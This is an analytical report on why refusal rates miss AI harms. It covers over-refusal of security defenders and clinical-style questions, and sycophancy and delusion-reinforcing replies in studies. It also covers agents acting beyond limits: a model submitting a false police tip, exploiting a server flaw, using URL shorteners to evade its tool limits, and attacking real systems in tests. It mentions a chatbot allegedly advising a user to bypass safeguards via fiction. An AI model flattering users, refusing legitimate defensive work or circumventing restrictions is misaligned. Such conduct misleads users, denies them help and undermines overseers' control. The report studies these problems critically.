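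Sexual deepfakes of adults who have not consented are similar. In January 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexually explicit deepfakes, xAI limited image generation to paying users, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

For material like this, a refusal rate comes close to measuring harm, because every failure to refuse produces something that is itself harmful. A regulator would still need to know how often people ask for it, but would not have to guess what they did with the answers.

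### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged the account because the user described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Mother Jones (2026), but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account without referring it to the police.

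After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it missed this one, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, and that if the company discovered the banned account today, it would refer it to the police.

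A ban is a stronger measure than a refusal because it is meant to stop all later requests too. The ban did not prevent this shooting, but the public facts don't show that it had no effect, or that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack. The shooter had other sources of help. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he gave her advice and money and agreed to broadcast the attack. Police had earlier seized guns from the family home but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. The coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI, how the shooter acquired the weapons, and what mental health services were available, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

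What ChatGPT told her is also in dispute. A later *Mother Jones* article alleges that ChatGPT gave her violent material about a classroom shooting and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the article does not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, persistence also worked for her within ChatGPT, much as it did for the GAO's covert testers, who got usable material from chatbots that had first refused.

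The most important decision may have been whether to call the police. British Columbia and the families of victims have sued OpenAI, arguing that the company could have prevented the shooting. We can't know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented it, particularly as officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. Reporting more users would also expose more private conversations to the police, and most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never commit any. A refusal test doesn't measure this decision, because an assistant that refused every violent request from this user would have scored 100% whether or not anyone alerted the police.

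### People in crisis

Researchers know much more about how often assistants turn away people with legitimate needs than about what happens to those people afterwards. This gap is serious when the person is suicidal.

In 2025, Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone would use an answer to enable suicide, according to Psychiatric News (2025). The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

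None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk rating, such as how to make sure that an attempt succeeds, which McBain told the Harvard Gazette (2025) was quite reassuring. The results were much worse for high-risk questions, one level down. ChatGPT answered these directly 78% of the time, as 404 Media reported, and it answered one about the lethality of poisons every time. Claude answered some of them. Gemini generally didn't answer any of the 30 questions, even those that the clinicians considered low-risk.

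A refusal test that used only questions from the two highest risk levels would therefore have ranked Gemini above ChatGPT. That ranking is probably right for preventing access to lethal information, but it doesn't count the benefit of answering someone who wants statistics for a school essay or is worried about a friend. The chatbots were also reluctant to answer questions from people seeking therapeutic help. In one question, which the clinicians rated medium-risk, a person reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice.

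When the chatbots in the study declined such a question, they usually directed people to professionals, friends or crisis hotlines, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*. Someone might then call the hotline and get better help than any chatbot could give, or might give up because asking once was hard enough. The study could not measure how common either outcome is, because the researchers wrote the questions themselves and no suicidal person read the replies.

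The clinicians also rated only the danger of answering each question, not the danger of refusing to answer it. A second set of ratings, for the harm a refusal might do, would have shown which refusals they thought were mistakes.

The study measured inappropriate responses rather than injuries, and it tested 2025 versions of the chatbots, which their developers have since replaced. But it shows that a single refusal rate can't describe good behaviour on questions about suicide, since a chatbot should refuse some and answer others, even though the wording may differ only slightly.

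### Security teams

People who defend computer systems often have to ask the same questions as attackers. They study malicious software and scan their own networks for weaknesses. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports how an AI model treated such requests in 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems while professionals attack them.

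Every request came from a defender, and the model refused 12.2% of them. The rates were much higher for some of the most important work:

| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Vocabulary seems to explain much of the pattern. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". Explaining that the work was authorised also made refusals more likely. When the researchers removed such explanations from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

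The model had some reason to distrust these explanations, because an attacker can type them just as easily, but no good reason to treat them as a sign of danger. Campbell recommends that companies handle authorisation outside the conversation, as OpenAI does by letting qualified security researchers apply for a more permissive model. An attacker would find an approved account harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

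Campbell argues that these refusals slow defenders' responses and weaken their analysis, while attackers face no equivalent constraint. The harm to defenders is plausible, especially when a team has minutes to stop an intrusion, but the figures cover only refusals, not breaches or lost time. The claim about attackers is too strong, because an attacker who uses the same model will meet refusals too, although attackers can often choose when to attack and try other models first.

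If a refused attacker can easily get help by rewording the request, so can a refused defender, and the refusal neither prevents nor causes much harm. A safeguard is worst when determined attackers learn to get around it but defenders, who encounter it unexpectedly in an emergency, do not.

### The Claude Fable 5 classifiers

Anthropic's conservative safeguards for Claude Fable 5 caused a similar dispute. In outside tests, they blocked many harmless questions. Classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5.

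What a user lost depended on how they reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in place of Fable 5. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got an outright refusal unless they had set up Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's results for both cases on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers had blocked. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

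Refusing a harmless exam question doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so this result measures lost help rather than harm. But a chemist who uses the model for similar questions would lose a useful answer more than a third of the time without the fallback, and would lose very little with it. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The classifiers therefore affected almost entirely people in a few fields, which an average over all users would hide.

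Results may suffer more on longer tasks, even with the fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched some of the work to Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may be due to task difficulty, since the classifiers mostly flagged scientific tasks, which could have been harder. The switch was also easy to miss because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer. A user could have relied on a weaker model's work while believing it came from Fable 5.

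The published figures don't include the number of dangerous requests the classifiers stopped, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare the classifiers' benefit with these drawbacks. The fallback makes the comparison harder. It spares honest users most of the loss, but it also passes attackers' questions to Opus 4.8, a capable model that may or may not help them.

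## What harm do flattering and emotionally validating answers do?

Safeguards like Fable 5's classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, and a quarrel with a sister isn't one. If a user asks about such a quarrel and the assistant replies that the user is right and the sister is selfish, it has answered the question without producing prohibited content and has probably pleased the user. Refusal tests don't normally include such requests, and if one did, the grader would record the reply as an ordinary answer.

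Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user beyond what the facts support. Researchers first measured it mostly as agreement with false claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach misses a more consequential kind of sycophancy. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts the user's words but still takes the user's side.

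Emotional validation means affirming what a user feels or believes. It can be sycophantic, as when an assistant tells a man with paranoid delusions that his neighbours really are spying on him, but telling a grieving man that his anger makes sense is not.

Refusals are rare even when these conversations become alarming. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models write the replies in real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. A classifier labelled 5.4% of those replies as refusals, 6.5% as disclaimers and 88.1% as normal.

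Many studies of these answers measure only what models write. Others measure changes in people's attitudes or habits, which could lead to harm later but aren't harm in themselves. Very few studies measure distress, and no experiment has measured serious injury.

### How training on approval can produce flattery

Developers usually train assistants on people's judgments of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people favour answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the assistant learns to agree.

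*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that sycophancy increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those that get high rewards. A particular bias in people's comparisons of answers predicts when the reward will favour agreement over correctness.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose that a user states a false belief and the model either agrees or corrects it. In a standard mathematical model of this training,

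new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds of preferring agreement)^k,

where k is larger the harder the developer optimises. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, their odds are 1.5. With k = 5, the new odds are about 1.9, so the model now agrees 65% of the time. But if raters preferred the agreeing answer in only 40% of comparisons, the same training would cut agreement to about 3%. Training on approval therefore produces flattery only if people approve of flattery.

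People often prefer sycophantic answers. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disapproved of what they had done, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the same adviser. In Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of an assistant, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

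People's first ratings of a warm assistant also tend to overstate how much they will like it later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions expressed emotion, joked and showed interest in the user, which is related to flattery but distinct from it. In the first conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who trained on ratings of single conversations would have overestimated the long-term appeal of warmth.

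### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal in training.

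Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its second, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of a user had made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

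OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but the release went ahead |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
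| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it seemed slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process | None |

OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on how models mirror users, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good metrics. It relied on the metrics and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

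By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI said it was validating doubts, "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

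Neither account gives a refusal rate, so we can't tell whether the update refused more or fewer dangerous requests than the previous version. But it could have refused every dangerous request and still had this problem, because the fault was in its ordinary answers. User approval, the measure that came closest to testing those answers, was higher for the faulty model. SecureBio's refusal test could catch the weak version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release because that model's fault was in how it refused.

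The episode is strong evidence about model behaviour, since OpenAI had every reason not to exaggerate it, but OpenAI didn't publish a count of people harmed over those few days, so the evidence about injury is weak. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Effects on people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, took the user's side. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They used an AI grader to find what share of the replies that took a clear position affirmed the user's action.

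On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. They affirmed 47% of the harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, although voters had judged the user to be wrong in all of them. The researchers chose only such disputes, so the human approval rate was 0% by design, and the comparison exaggerates the gap between models and people.

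The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. All of them then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic replies changed the average ratings, compared with the disapproving ones:

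| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these changes were about one point on the first scale and half a point on the second. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

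A warm tone made no significant difference to these effects, so making an assistant sound less friendly would probably not remove them. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI model also made no significant difference. They trusted the advice less, but it influenced them just as much.

The main weakness of the experiments is that participants received either approval or disapproval, so the results combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as implied approval.

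Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with this by having a second model call remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or make them less able to see the other side, than a conversation with the neutral one did. The two results don't contradict each other, because blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, but they suggest that part of the effect in the earlier experiments came from the criticism. Flattery also probably does more harm to someone who would otherwise have asked a frank friend than to someone who would have asked nobody.

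These experiments establish only a risk factor for harm, because they measured what people intended just after reading a reply, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. If harm did follow, some of it would fall on the other person in the dispute. A survey of users would miss that harm, because that person never used the assistant.

### Effects over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful.

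People who used the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7. This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time.

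This result is closer to harm than a change in intentions, because people reported that part of their lives had become slightly worse. But it was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's four main outcomes. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of those: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above others. On the fourth, people with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

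Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects like these could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is reasonable if the effects last, but a three-week trial can't show whether they grow, level off or disappear. The trial does show how sycophancy affects people, but its assistants ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how sycophantic today's products are.

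Kirk and colleagues followed 2,028 UK adults who talked with their altered model every weekday for four weeks, and compared them with 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Relationship-seeking versions of the model increased participants' sadness by about 6 percentage points when conversations ended, compared with the colder versions. The sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood by the model over time.

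That sadness is mild distress, and people also feel sad when a good holiday ends. It is more worrying that participants grew more attached while four weeks of use gave no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (the participant's own choice, a personal daily prompt or an impersonal daily prompt). Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional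 Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. After adjustment for starting levels, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the trial lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), with less contact with others (−0.05), more dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04).

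The trial doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. A bad month might make someone both feel lonelier and chat more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who use companion chatbots, has the same problem. It found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few people to talk to.

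Loneliness fell slightly across all nine groups during the trial, as did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the holidays or the time of year.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence. After adjusting for daily usage, people who spoke with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. Those given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. The adjustment can distort these comparisons, though, because the treatment itself changed usage, which ranged from 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice.

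The trial also didn't vary sycophancy, so we can't use it to measure how much harm flattery does. It provides only weak evidence about validation. The text version validated users' feelings in 15.5% of its messages, compared with 8.7% for the neutral voice, and people who typed did slightly worse at average levels of use. Among heavy users, however, those who used the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those who typed. The neutral voice also failed to offer support most often. A developer who removed all warmth from an assistant might therefore replace one problem with another.

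### When support helps

Flattering answers comfort people, at least for a while. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with an assistant, the sycophantic version gave them about half a standard deviation more emotional support than the neutral one, and made them feel more valued by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. It gave them no more useful information. For someone who mainly needs to calm down before a difficult day, comfort may be worth having even without better advice.

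There is also evidence that chatbots built for therapy can help. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues' *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites trials of two, Woebot and Tess, in which users' symptoms improved in the short term. But it also cites a review that found limited evidence that such programs do better than active controls (comparison groups that get some other form of help or attention). Part of the benefit may come from having any help at all.

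Woebot and Tess were also structured systems from before 2019, with much less freedom in what they could write than ChatGPT has. Their results show that software can comfort people without endorsing whatever they believe, but not that a general assistant will do so, particularly if its developer trains it on user approval.

The benefits and the harms may fall on different people. If an assistant slightly comforts a million users and makes one user's psychosis much worse, its average effect on well-being could look positive. A trial of a few hundred healthy volunteers would be unlikely to include that user, and an ethical trial would try to exclude people with psychosis.

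### Conversations with delusional users

Because researchers can't ethically expose people with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, they usually simulate the user. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, which tests models in 12-step conversations where a simulated user's delusion develops. The conversations are based on reported cases. All the models tested tended to perpetuate delusions, enable harm and offer too little safety advice.

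Spiral-Bench, which Sam Paech released in August 2025, has an AI model play an open-minded, trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Some seekers pursue conspiracy theories and others behave manically. GPT-5 scores each turn. The model being tested earns points for contradicting harmful claims or suggesting professional help, and loses them for flattery, affirming delusions and giving dangerous advice. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 led the first results with 87 out of 100, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 came last with 22.4. Those models are now old, and GPT-5 may have benefited from grading itself.

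A model's score for "delusion safety" depends heavily on which users the tester simulates. In *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), Tim Hua notes that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well in his own test, which used different characters. He concludes that the model was susceptible to one kind of user and not to others. A single delusion safety score can therefore mislead in the same way as a single refusal rate.

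Results also depend on which version of the product researchers test. Most tests use a programming interface rather than the app that the public uses. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found large differences between the app and the interface. In the app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, so developers can reduce this behaviour.

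Moore and colleagues used real conversations from their 18 participants instead of a simulated user. They selected 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. For each message from the participant, a new model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. An AI grader then checked each reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, claiming great significance for the user's ideas or declaring love.

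These are some of the results for delusional behaviours, a group that includes endorsing the user's delusions:

| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

The fall from 86.2% to 15.6% exaggerates OpenAI's progress. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o scored only 50.3% when the researchers retested it. They had selected its worst replies, so new ones were likely to be better. The original product may also have had memory or instructions that the test left out. The fairer comparison is from 50.3% to 15.6%, still a large improvement.

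But some newer or larger models did worse. GPT-4o endorsed delusions more than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 behaved romantically or claimed a personal bond more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In one conversation about whether an AI was alive, a larger Qwen model's written reasoning showed it treating the exchange as a story in which it could claim to be alive through the user's love.

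Replies got worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with the normal excerpt to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Longer histories contain more bad replies for the model to copy, but even after adjustment for that, each additional 100 messages increased GPT-5.4's delusional behaviours by about 4 percentage points and reduced its efforts to discourage harm by about the same amount.

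The excerpts come from people who suffered harm, but the new results describe only model behaviour. None of the participants read the new replies, and someone who had met scepticism early on might never have sent the later messages. The AI grader agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time, and 18 people can't represent everyone at risk. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that earlier test designs can't detect cumulative deterioration, which is crucial to understanding these cases. Evidence that chatbots contribute to real crises has to come from usage records and individual cases.

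An assistant can also avoid flattery and still fail the user. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, had the lowest sycophancy rate in the test, at 9.9%. But when users talked about hurting themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5.0% of replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Skill at refusing doesn't predict how a model treats a delusional user either. Grok 4.20 was the best of 19 models at telling dual-use biology requests from benign ones in Weidener and colleagues' refusal test. In the delusion test, its version without reasoning reinforced delusions more than any other model. The two tests may have used different settings, and one model doesn't establish a general pattern. But a company that chose Grok for a counselling app because of its refusals would have picked the model that did worst with delusional users.

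## What harm comes from helpful answers and actions that go wrong?

Even without flattery, an assistant's answer to an ordinary question can harm the person who asked if it is wrong, or so confusing that they act on the wrong part of it. Agents, which are assistants that act through tools such as a web browser, can also do damage directly while carrying out a harmless task.

### A trial of chatbots for medical decisions

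In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

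Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

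| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Right course of action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points when participants, rather than the researchers, described the problem to the model. It fell by at least 34 more points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had given its advice.

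Participants often left out important symptoms that a doctor would normally ask about. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

Participants also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

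Some of the advice was dangerous. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One participant's chatbot correctly advised seeking emergency care, but the other's recommended lying down in a dark room. An over-refusal test would count both replies as successes because the model answered.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, so the trial gives no evidence that chatbots made this decision worse. But the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. A chatbot that refused every question would have left its users in roughly the control group's position, so they would have done no worse in these scenarios than they did with the chatbots' answers.

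That conclusion may not apply to patients. None of the participants faced the consequences of their decisions, and the scenarios covered common conditions whose symptoms people may already recognise. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

Two kinds of test without human participants failed to predict these results. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60% on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. The researchers then replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of the people they replaced. Other tests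 in which software plays the user, including OpenAI's mental-health tests, may have the same problem.

### Medical advice from newer models

The models in the trial are now old, and Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. Newer models do better on medical tests. OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, which scores health answers from 0 to 100 against written criteria, and on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on the professional version, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8 for the earlier GPT-5.5. On the original test, the three models scored 58.3, 57.0 and 56.5, so most of the measured improvement is in answers for clinicians.

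OpenAI also tested Astra on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported mistake. It should therefore give bad advice less often, including on medicine.

Neither test measures what people do with the answers, which is where the trial found the larger loss. HealthBench can even make the problem worse by rewarding long answers, which have more chances to meet its criteria. OpenAI now deducts points for length, but a frightened person may still find a thorough answer harder to use than a short one. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better decisions or just widen the gap between the models and their users.

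Some people clearly benefit. Testimonies from patients who used a chatbot to diagnose themselves correctly are now common, and Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 news story in which ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed. In their own trial, some participants steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. Such cases show that a chatbot can help where doctors have not, but not how often, because people are more likely to publicise a correct diagnosis than an unremarkable wrong one.

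### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An AI agent can cause harm directly, without a person acting on its answer. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site that collects tips from the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder listed there.

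The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. If it had reached the police, a detective might have wasted time on it, or a victim's family might have had false hope.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

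Anthropic found most of the cases by reading transcripts after the fact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs where Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate how common the behaviour is.

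In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such actions. Anthropic reports that the tools blocked every case it had described. It is also changing its training to make this behaviour less likely.

### Why a refusal test misses these cases

Anthropic's request to Haiku was harmless, so a refusal test would leave it out, and an over-refusal test would count refusing it as a mistake. Haiku could have refused every user who asked for help lying to the police and still submitted the tip, because nobody asked it to lie.

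A grader who read only the text of the form would also miss the most important fact, that the website was real. The same words typed into a test copy of the site would have harmed nobody.

More serious cases have come from cybersecurity tests, where the task sounds dangerous but the tester has authorised it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. The harm came from which computers Mythos 5 attacked, but a count of refusals would have shown only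 whether it agreed to take the test.

### How testers grade actions

Testing an agent's actions requires an environment where it can act. OpenAI tested its models in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project-management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The score is the share of runs that end in an unintended outcome, such as a purchase the user never approved.

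OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

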